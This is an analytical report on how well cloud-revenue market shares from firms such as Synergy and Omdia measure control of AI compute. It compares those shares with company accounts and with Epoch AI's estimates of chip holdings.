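# Cloud revenue shares and installed AI compute: how well one measures control of the other

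## What does it mean to control AI compute, and what could measure it?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. A large fleet of these chips costs billions of dollars, so few organisations can afford one, and researchers and regulators want to know which organisations have them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates these holdings from public evidence because, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it all influence the course of AI.

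Companies seldom disclose how many chips they hold, but they report revenue every quarter. Analysts use the reports of cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to calculate market shares, and writers then use those shares in place of the missing figures. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), a study of electricity demand, openly uses market shares as proxies for the relative size of data-centre operators because their exact shares of total capacity are not public.

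In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon took 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The inference at issue is that because these three companies take about 60% of cloud revenue, they control about 60% of AI compute.

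Few writers say this so directly, and more often their wording blurs the difference between revenue and machines. Ramzanali (2025) wrote in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* that the three providers control two-thirds of cloud computing "revenues", which is what the analysts measure. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) says the same three companies control two-thirds of the "global cloud compute market", which a reader could easily take as a statement about machines. The trade publication Computer Weekly went further and called the companies' hold on the cloud perhaps their most powerful tool for dominating the AI industry.

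For cloud revenue shares to measure control of AI compute, three things would have to be true. The ratio of cloud revenue to AI chips would have to be roughly the same at every company, companies outside the cloud business would have to own few chips, and owning chips or selling time on them would have to amount to control. None of these conditions is obviously true. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argued that the supply of computing power to AI firms needs its own analysis, separate from market shares in general cloud computing. CERRE called the large providers' position in AI very strong but considered the general cloud figures the wrong evidence for it.

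### What the chips do, and what a cloud company sells

One of the two main jobs of AI chips is training. A developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through a model, and the chips repeatedly calculate how far the model's output was from the target and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The chips divide this work and constantly exchange results, so a large training run generally needs many closely connected chips reserved for weeks or months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest systems already had more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

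Inference means running a finished model, as when someone types a question into ChatGPT and chips compute the answer. Each request takes much less computation than a training run, but a popular product receives requests all day, and the developer can spread the work over many sites. Developers also use chips for research, meaning the trial runs and experiments before a full training run. Many AI chips can do training, inference or research, so a company short of capacity has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

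A developer without enough chips can rent them from a cloud company. Cloud companies sell at three levels. At the most basic level, infrastructure, the customer rents processors, storage and network connections and decides what to run on them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the common pricing method, an hourly price per GPU with storage and network use billed separately. A platform adds ready-made tools, such as databases or systems for building applications, so the customer manages less of the underlying system. Finished software is a complete product, such as an email service or a chatbot, and its buyer has no control over the chips it runs on.

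One chip can earn money at any of these levels. A provider can rent it out by the hour, run a model on it and charge per request, or use it to power a subscription product. *Big AI* (van der Vlist et al., 2024) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built infrastructure, models and applications into their cloud platforms. Market shares therefore depend on where an analyst draws the line between levels. The total in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* covers infrastructure, platforms and hosted private cloud, which is capacity that a provider runs for a single customer. Much of what customers buy under those headings, including ordinary storage and web hosting, needs no AI chip.

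In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) counted different services because they wanted to know which companies could help a government enforce rules on AI. They included infrastructure and some platforms but left out finished software, because its buyers cannot use it to train a model. They also wrote of "compute providers" and avoided the word "cloud", which they thought described a business model more than an activity. That let them include Meta, which supplies computing mostly to itself.

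### Four kinds of control

Owning chips is the most familiar kind of control. An owner decides what its chips do, except where it has signed that decision away. The relevant measure is owned compute, the total computing power of the chips a company has acquired, whoever uses them. Ownership is not always simple, since outside investors may hold part of a data centre through a joint venture, or lenders may have a claim on it. Epoch AI therefore attributes chips informally. It aims to describe who controls the computing power, and warns readers against using its figures as a guide to the companies' assets.

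A company can also control compute by renting it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models), own very little of the hardware they use, but their contracts let them decide which models to train and which products to run on it. The measure that reflects this control is used compute, the computing power a company has at its disposal, whether owned or rented. Renting also places obligations on the tenant. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing and owes much of it even if customers make little use of its models, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Companies that own many chips may rent more. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Google, one of the largest owners, agreed in June 2026 to rent roughly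 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI.

Control can also mean a seller's power over its customers. A company that sells access to compute sets prices and terms and chooses which customers to supply first when capacity is short. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places cloud providers between chipmakers and model developers, and argues that developers' dependence on such suppliers is a source of power, because when few companies supply something scarce, they can limit who enters the market. Revenue share, which records what customers paid, is a reasonable first measure of bargaining power in the cloud market as a whole. For AI in particular, a better measure would be merchant compute, the part of a company's own compute that it offers for rent to outsiders. But merchant compute leaves out capacity that a company rents out without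 owning. Microsoft, for example, acquires some capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and rents it to its own customers.

The power to refuse or reallocate capacity is the hardest to measure. Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use this power on a government's behalf, by limiting a customer's access or turning away a developer that lacks a required licence. A provider could do the same for commercial reasons. The contract determines how quickly it could act, and a recent case shows that a contract can change a great deal while the chips keep the same owner.

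In May 2026 Anthropic began renting capacity from SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with the US securities regulator. SpaceX's June prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told the regulator that if the deal ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or could serve its own models. This was practical because SpaceX already shared the sites with Anthropic. The prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026) describes SpaceX training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two data centres covered by the Anthropic agreements. By October the companies had enlarged the deal and delayed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

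An ownership count assigns those GPUs to SpaceX throughout, while a count of used compute assigns them to Anthropic. Neither count reflects the change in how soon SpaceX could take them back or how soon Anthropic could end its use of them. No one publishes a regular figure for this. A useful one would be the amount of running capacity that an owner could lawfully withdraw from its tenants within, say, 90 days, but calculating it would require access to the contracts.

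### Flows, stocks and the life of a chip

Revenue is a flow, measured over a period, and a chip fleet is a stock, measured at a date, so estimating one from the other takes several more facts. Quarterly revenue from renting out chips is roughly the computing power that customers rented, multiplied by the hours in the quarter (about 2,190) and the hourly price. Suppose a company rents out the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips around the clock. It takes in about $4.4 billion in the quarter at $2 per chip per hour, or about $6.6 billion at $3. If it doubles its fleet on the last day of the quarter, that quarter's revenue will barely change.

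Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many chips a company acquires each quarter, alongside the total it has accumulated. A company that began buying late can lead in quarterly purchases and still own far fewer chips than its rivals. Comparing a quarter's revenue with that quarter's purchases would also be a mismatch, because customers are mostly paying for time on chips that arrived earlier.

The size of the stock depends on when chips are counted. Suppose Nvidia delivers a batch of chips in November to the firm that assembles a cloud company's servers. Nvidia records the sale on delivery, and Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on such sales, so the batch already counts towards the cloud company's owned compute. Moving the servers to a data centre and installing them can take weeks or months. They join the company's operational compute only when they are running, perhaps in February. If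 the company then offers them for rent, they also become merchant compute. Once a customer such as Anthropic rents them, they count towards Anthropic's used compute but remain part of the cloud company's owned compute, so adding owned compute to used compute would count the batch twice.

A company can also own much more compute than its AI laboratory uses. Google divides its chips among cloud customers, internal work such as search and advertising, and Google DeepMind, which develops its frontier models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore treats Google and Google DeepMind separately, and attributes to Google DeepMind only the compute available to it.

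### Counting chips and measuring concentration

A plain count of chips would treat an old, slow chip as the equal of a new one. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second (8-bit numbers are a compact, low-precision format common in AI work), divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips:

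H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead. The unit measures only peak arithmetic performance, not a chip's memory or the network that connects it to other chips.

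With shares in hand, of revenue or of H100e, there are two standard ways to express how concentrated a market is. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few companies; the 61% in the opening claim is a three-company ratio. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny companies to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Three companies with 20% each add 1,200 to the index, while three with 50%, 5% and 5% add 2,550, even though each group has a combined share of 60%.

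Neither measure depends on which company holds which share, and this matters a good deal when inferring compute from revenue. In a hypothetical market, four companies together have $100 billion of quarterly cloud revenue and 10 million H100e.

| Company | Share of cloud revenue | Owned compute (million H100e) | Share of owned compute | Merchant compute (million H100e) | Share of merchant compute |
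|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40% | 2.0 | 20% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Birch | 30% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Cedar | 20% | 4.0 | 40% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Dogwood | 10% | 3.0 | 30% | 0.5 | 10% |

Alder has a large older business in storage and web hosting, which brings in revenue without AI chips. Dogwood keeps most of its chips for its own products. Alder leads in revenue and Cedar in chips. Anyone who looked only at concentration would miss this difference and conclude that revenue was an excellent guide to compute, because the three largest shares add up to 90% and the HHI is 3,000 on every measure. The three companies that take 90% of the revenue own 70% of the compute, because Dogwood, last in revenue, is the second-largest owner. The same three do hold 90% of the merchant compute, though in a different order, so inferring from their revenue that they control 90% of compute is right for merchant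 compute but wrong for total compute.

Suppose a developer, Elm, owns no chips and sells no cloud services. It rents 0.4 million H100e from Alder and 0.8 million from Cedar, so it can use more computing power than Birch owns, but it doesn't appear in the table. If the contract lets Cedar end the rental on 90 days' notice, Cedar can remove two thirds of Elm's capacity in about that time, and Cedar's share of owned compute would stay at 40%.

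## What do published cloud revenue shares count, and who produces them?

The 61% share that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in the third quarter of 2026 is an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm founded in 1999. It now belongs to TechInsights, a company best known for analysing semiconductors. Synergy sells subscribers a detailed database of cloud revenue and publishes a short free release each quarter with the size of the market, the shares of the three largest companies and the names of the fastest-growing smaller ones. Trade publications such as CRN also obtain shares for some of the smaller companies.

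Synergy's count covers infrastructure, platforms and hosted private cloud, including generative-AI offerings, from more than 120 providers, according to *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, TechInsights' description for prospective subscribers. The count excludes finished software and the computing a company does for itself.

No large company reports its revenue under exactly these headings, so Synergy starts from the published accounts and estimates how much of each company's revenue belongs in its market. TechInsights' *Cloud, Collaboration & Data Center Intelligence* describes the product as "vendor-level revenue estimates". Synergy also publishes its headline numbers early. It issued *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) on July 30, when most of the major providers had reported but some had not. Subscribers get the full detail five to eight weeks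 after a quarter ends. Oracle's first fiscal quarter runs from June to August, so its place in a July-to-September ranking involves some approximation.

The table shows the shares over five quarters. The figures for the end of 2025 come from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, those for early 2026 from *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026), and the latest from Haranas.

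| Quarter | Market total ($ billion) | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 106.9 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Q4 2025 | 119.1 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q1 2026 | 128.6 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 143.4 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | 168 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

(The shares for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 62%. Synergy's own total of 63% differs because of rounding.)

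The combined share held steady for a year while Google gained on Amazon, then fell by an unusual two points in one quarter. John Dinsdale, Synergy Research Group's chief analyst, said in the firm's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) that shares hardly move from one quarter to the next in a market this size. The drop came as smaller companies grew very quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Oracle and Alibaba each had 4%, SpaceX (with xAI) had 3%, and CoreWeave, Salesforce and Anthropic each had 2%. Anthropic presumably qualifies because it sells access to its models. Another twelve companies, including OpenAI, Huawei and Snowflake, had around 1% each.

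Rounding has little effect on Amazon's share but a large one on those of smaller companies. In a $168 billion market, a published share of 2% can mean revenue of $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion, so one company may have two thirds more revenue than another with the same published share.

### Checking the shares against company accounts

Anyone can check these shares by dividing a company's reported cloud revenue by Synergy's market total. The table does this for the third quarter of 2026, using the revenues Haranas lists. The last column works backwards from the published share, allowing for rounding.

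| Company and reported line | Reported revenue ($ billion) | Divided by $168 billion | Synergy's share | Revenue implied by Synergy's share ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Amazon Web Services, AWS) | 46.0 | 27.4% | 26% | 42.8–44.5 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 33.2 | 19.8% | 19% | 31.1–32.8 |
| Google (Google Cloud) | 30.7 | 18.3% | 16% | 26.0–27.7 |
| Oracle (total cloud) | 11.6 | 6.9% | 4% | 5.9–7.6 |
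| Alibaba (external cloud) | 7.1 | 4.2% | 4% | 5.9–7.6 |

The published shares are reasonably consistent with the companies' reported revenue. Each of the top three reports more revenue than Synergy credits to it, as expected if Synergy removes items outside its market. Without those deductions, the three would have 65% of the market instead of 61%. The size of each gap depends on what the company includes in the revenue line it reports.

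Oracle has the largest gap for its size because its total combines rented infrastructure with finished business software, such as accounting and personnel systems. Amazon's gap is small relative to its revenue. According to a comparison by The Information, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft gets creative with cloud reporting numbers but so does everyone else*, AWS sells mainly storage and computing power and has few applications. The $2 billion or so that Synergy leaves out probably comes from the little finished software AWS sells, though the free releases don't itemise it.

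Google Cloud is a more mixed business. It includes Workspace, Google's office software, which Synergy's definition excludes, and it now includes hardware. Google began delivering complete TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* says Google reports the sales under Google Cloud. By the third quarter these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the division's growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Customers buy these systems rather than rent them, so this revenue shouldn't count as spending on cloud services.

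But hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Google Cloud's reported revenue and the amount implied by Synergy's share. The gap grew from about $1 billion at the end of 2025 to about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before Google delivered any systems, and to about $4 billion in the third quarter. Some other part of Google Cloud outside Synergy's market must also have been growing, unless Synergy's estimate was a little low.

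The simple division will become less reliable for Google. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google will sell $84 billion of TPU systems in 2027. That would average $21 billion a quarter, two thirds of Google Cloud's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### Microsoft's several clouds

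Microsoft's share is the hardest to calculate because the company has used the word "cloud" for several different totals. In the first quarter of 2026, Azure earned $26.0 billion in revenue. Intelligent Cloud, a segment that also contained software for customers' own servers, earned $34.7 billion. "Microsoft Cloud", which includes online office software and parts of LinkedIn, earned $54.5 billion. Dividing these figures by Synergy's total for that quarter gives 20%, 27% and 42%. The last would put Microsoft well ahead of Amazon, but much of that revenue comes from outside the market Synergy measures.

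The trade press sometimes prints a market share beside a revenue figure that doesn't match it. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* printed Microsoft's 20% share beside Intelligent Cloud's revenue of $39.3 billion, which is 27% of the market total. Azure's revenue that quarter was $29.4 billion, which is about 20% of the total.

CRN had little choice at the time, because Microsoft published quarterly growth rates for Azure but not its revenue. Outsiders estimated the revenue in different ways. In October 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) put Azure's annual revenue at nearly $69 billion, while Wells Fargo put it at $62 billion. Futurum Group's *Amazon and Microsoft Rule the Cloud* had earlier estimated Azure's revenue from its market share, which is circular if that share is itself based on an estimate of Azure's revenue.

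Most of the guessing about Azure's revenue ended in September 2026, when Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) gave the figures in dollars for the previous eight quarters. At the same time, Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure, moving GitHub, other developer tools and a security assistant into its office-software line, and a healthcare business elsewhere. The remaining revenue is close to what Synergy tries to count, namely computing and AI services that customers pay for as they use them, plus virtual desktops.

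These figures can be used to check Synergy's earlier estimates. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Azure's revenue under the new definition was 20.9%, 20.3%, 20.2%, 20.5% and 19.8% of Synergy's market. Synergy's published shares for Microsoft were 20%, 21%, 21%, 20% and 19%. The published share therefore rose by a point in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Azure was growing more slowly than the market. Even with the most favourable rounding, that rise required the revenue behind the share to grow by at least 10%, but Azure grew by 8%. The products that Microsoft later removed from Azure might account for some of the difference. Even so, a one-point change in Microsoft's share is too small to support any conclusion about its position.

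### How classification moves the shares

A share can also change when an analyst moves revenue from one category to another. In a footnote to *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), Synergy said it had reviewed Azure and now counted some of its revenue as finished software. This lowered Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure services and raised its share of the software market, but did not change what its customers bought or the chips in its data centres.

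Synergy also revises its past figures. The shares it first published for the third quarter of 2024 were 31%, 20% and 13%, or 64% together. A year later, *Cloud Market Share Trends* put the three companies' combined share for that quarter at 62%, a difference that rounding could explain only in an extreme case. Synergy first announced a market total of $106.9 billion for the third quarter of 2025; the 55% growth it reported a year later implies about $108 billion. These revisions are small, but a trend compiled from old press releases will mix them with real changes.

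The total may count some spending twice. Snowflake, which has about 1% of the market, sells a data platform that runs on other companies' clouds, and theCUBE Research notes that it bundles AWS infrastructure into its product. When a customer pays Snowflake, the full payment counts as Snowflake's revenue, and the part passed on to Amazon can count again as Amazon's. The same can happen with Anthropic, which rents chips in order to sell access to its models. Synergy's quarterly releases don't indicate that it deducts such payments. If it doesn't, the $168 billion is what providers billed in total, and final customers spent somewhat less.

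### Other firms, other shares

Competing firms' estimates of market share differ from Synergy's by more than Synergy's own estimates usually change in a year. For the third quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon had 32% of a $102.6 billion market, Microsoft 22% and Google 11%, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2025). Synergy estimated their shares at 29%, 20% and 13% of a $106.9 billion market.

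Omdia and Synergy define the cloud market in overlapping but different ways. Omdia counts revenue from infrastructure, platforms and some related ways of renting servers and running programs on them, as long as a third party hosts the service and customers reach it over the internet. It doesn't list hosted private cloud, which Synergy includes. Omdia's narrower market helps explain why its shares for Amazon and Microsoft are higher, since the same revenue is a larger part of a smaller total.

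It can't explain Google, whose share should have gone up too. The two firms disagree about how much cloud infrastructure revenue Google had. Omdia's 11% implies about $11.3 billion, and Synergy's 13% about $13.9 billion. Google Cloud reported $15.2 billion for the quarter, so Omdia excluded almost $4 billion as something other than cloud infrastructure, while Synergy excluded a little over $1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports one total for the division, so an outsider can't easily tell which estimate is closer.

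Omdia's shares imply revenue of about $32.8 billion for Amazon and $22.6 billion for Microsoft, very close to the $33 billion that AWS reported and the $22.4 billion that Microsoft later gave for Azure. Omdia seems to have counted nearly all of AWS's and Azure's revenue and left out part of Google's, whereas Synergy appears to have left out a little from each of the three. As a result, Google's revenue is 45% of Amazon's on Synergy's shares but 34% on Omdia's.

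Gartner, the best-known firm in this business, also estimates each company's revenue from surveys, company briefings and public accounts. It says it then adjusts the results to fit its own market definitions, which can change the shares substantially. The Information's 2022 comparison used Gartner shares of 39% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* reported Synergy shares of 33% and 20% for the third quarter of 2021. Gartner's ranking covered only infrastructure, where Amazon was strongest, while Synergy's also covered platforms and hosted private cloud.

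All the firms rank the top three providers in the same order. Their estimates of the top three's combined share are also fairly close, at 66% from Omdia and 63% from Synergy for the third quarter of 2025. The firms differ on the individual shares, so these figures give only weak support to an argument that depends on whether Google has 11% or 13% of the market.

### The 68% figure

CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 68% of all enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services in the fourth quarter of 2025. It also listed their individual shares as 28%, 21% and 14%, which add up to 63%.

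Both numbers rest on Synergy's estimates, but they describe different markets. In its release for that quarter, Synergy said the three companies' dominance was "even more pronounced in public cloud", where they had 68%. Public cloud includes infrastructure and platforms that many customers share, but excludes hosted private cloud. CRN reported the 68% as the companies' share of the wider market.

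The three companies' 63% share of $119.1 billion is about $75 billion. If nearly all of that was public cloud revenue and made up 68% of the public cloud market, that market was worth about $110 billion. This leaves about $9 billion for hosted private cloud, which is consistent with Synergy's statement that public services are the bulk of the total.

CRN made the same mistake for the second quarter of 2026, giving 67% instead of 63%. BTW Media made it for the first quarter, in a sentence that also gave the three companies' separate shares. The mistake is easy to make because each of these releases lists the companies' separate shares of the whole market but gives a combined share only for public cloud. It may also have reached the policy literature. Ramzanali's statement that three providers control two-thirds of cloud revenues is closer to Synergy's public cloud figure, or Omdia's 66%, than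 to the 61% to 63% that Synergy gives for the whole market.

### Revenue from AI alone

Revenue from AI services alone, broken down by company, would be a better starting point for a question about AI chips. Synergy Research Group collects such data, but its free releases contain only fragments of it. According to Synergy, revenue from renting out GPUs was growing by more than 200% a year in the third quarter of 2025. *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone* reported that cloud services specific to generative AI were growing by 140% to 180%. A year later, they were growing by 165%. These growth rates come without dollar amounts, so they can't be used to calculate any company's share.

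Synergy estimated that neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, had 5% of the whole cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, or about $6.4 billion, and "a substantially larger share of AI-focused segments". A ranking by AI revenue would therefore give more weight to neoclouds and less to the providers with large older businesses. Synergy provides the figures needed to calculate how much more only to its subscribers.

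Some cloud companies publish AI revenue figures. Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 123%. That is a little over $9 billion a quarter, compared with $26 billion for Azure. The AI figure can't be treated as a share of Azure's revenue, because Microsoft decides what counts as AI and may include subscriptions to AI software as well as rented chips. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* reports that Google's AI products for businesses were bringing in "several billion dollars" a quarter in late 2025. Market shares can't be calculated from the Microsoft and Google totals, because they count different things and Google's is too vague.

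Outsiders also can't separate out what the largest AI developers spend. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) reports that OpenAI has contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of Azure's revenue comes from OpenAI. Microsoft has said only that nearly 90% of its Microsoft Cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers. Microsoft Cloud had somewhat more than $200 billion in revenue that year, so frontier developers paid roughly $20 billion. If all of that went to Azure, it made up about a fifth of Azure's revenue.

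Even a complete series would measure the use of AI chips imperfectly. "GPU rental", taken literally, leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are not GPUs. A count of generative-AI services would include them, but it would also include payments for access to a model, which cover the model as well as the chips. Dinsdale adds that AI has raised sales across the broader range of cloud services, so some of the revenue that AI creates is counted as ordinary storage or database spending. When Google uses TPUs to answer a search query, or Meta uses GPUs to choose an advertisement, no cloud customer pays for the computation, so it won't appear in any series of cloud revenue.

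## How are chip holdings estimated, and how firm are the estimates?

Most figures for chip holdings come from one dataset, AI Chip Owners. Epoch AI presented it in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) and estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres. The dataset also has entries for xAI, CoreWeave and Chinese customers, and puts everyone else under "Other".

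To build the dataset, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each chipmaker has sold, then works out who bought them. Neither buyers nor sellers regularly publish chip counts, so both steps start mainly from what chipmakers earned and what their customers spent.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute, and its accounts give the most to work with. In the year to January 2025 its data-centre division earned $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was "compute", meaning chips and servers, and the rest networking equipment. Epoch AI takes the compute revenue, removes a few per cent for software and cloud services, and divides the remainder among chip models according to what Nvidia's executives told investors each quarter. It then applies a simple formula to each model:

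number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price of the model

Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, then its newest chip, at about $43,000 each, for $23.3 billion of revenue. A B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the quarter's B300s equal 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Price is the least certain part of the estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish an average price, and the H100 prices in press and analyst reports in 2024 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI used $25,000 to $32,000 for that year. Some customers also buy complete servers from Nvidia, so part of the compute revenue pays for other components.

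Epoch AI's model can be checked against totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is about 7% lower than Huang's.

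That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found a software error that had made Nvidia's prices too high in its model. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's own total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back close to its original value. Huang's statement is therefore partly an input to the estimate and isn't an independent test of it.

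### Dividing Nvidia's chips among the buyers

Nvidia doesn't name its large customers when it reports results, but it often gives their combined share of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI collected these statements.

| Quarter ending | Customers as Nvidia described them | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
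| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |

Epoch AI assumes that "large cloud service providers" means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that the last row adds Meta, which has no cloud division. If so, four companies accounted for about half of revenue in mid-2025 and five accounted for only slightly more at the turn of the year, so the largest buyers' share had fallen. Nvidia's statements are themselves estimates, because server manufacturers buy many of the chips first and Nvidia has to infer from purchase orders and other records where they will end up.

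Epoch AI uses two outside estimates to divide that half among individual companies. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia, which also publishes cloud revenue shares, estimated how many Hopper chips each company bought in 2024. The last two columns give the shares of data-centre revenue that Epoch AI adopted.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Adopted share, 2024 | Adopted share, 2025 |
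|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

The adopted shares are higher than Bloomberg's mainly because data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. A company that accounts for 19% of total revenue therefore accounts for roughly 21% of data-centre revenue.

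Bloomberg and Omdia agree that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta. They don't independently agree on the amounts, because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's chip counts so that the five companies would add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to fit Bloomberg's. Omdia's raw counts are well below Epoch AI's and hard to reconcile with Meta's January 2024 announcement that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure. Meta never confirmed that it bought that many.

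### The check against capital spending

Both outside estimates date from 2024 or the start of 2025, and Nvidia's shipments, measured in H100e, almost tripled in 2025. Epoch AI therefore had to adjust the old shares for that year using capital expenditure, which companies report every quarter without specifying how much they spend on AI chips. This method works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia.

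Epoch AI raised Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue from 11% to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, which Epoch AI thought unlikely. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion that year, so the two percentage points are worth about $4 billion of equipment.

Epoch AI also estimated purchases directly from the two companies' budgets. This gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's output and Microsoft 18%, both lower than the shares Epoch adopted. Epoch considers the results consistent with its other evidence, which is fair given how rough the calculation is. But such a rough calculation can only reveal large errors, and wouldn't show whether Microsoft bought 18% or 21%.

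The method is even less useful for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on chips they design themselves, and Amazon also spends on warehouses. Epoch AI estimates about 9% for each and rules out a fall to 5% or below, mainly because the press reported that both had ordered Blackwell systems worth $10 billion or more.

### The discount for large buyers

Hyperscalers probably pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of chip revenue would understate their share of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that they pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for servers. Epoch AI corrects for this difference.

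Let p be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the chips sold. They pay p(1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays p, so the average price is

h·p(1 − d) + (1 − h)·p = p(1 − h·d)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because its real price is lower. The correction is the ratio of the average price to the hyperscaler's price:

p(1 − h·d) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − h·d)/(1 − d)

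With h = 50%, the two ends of the discount range give:

- d = 5%: (1 − 0.025)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.975/0.95 ≈ 1.03
- d = 10%: (1 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06

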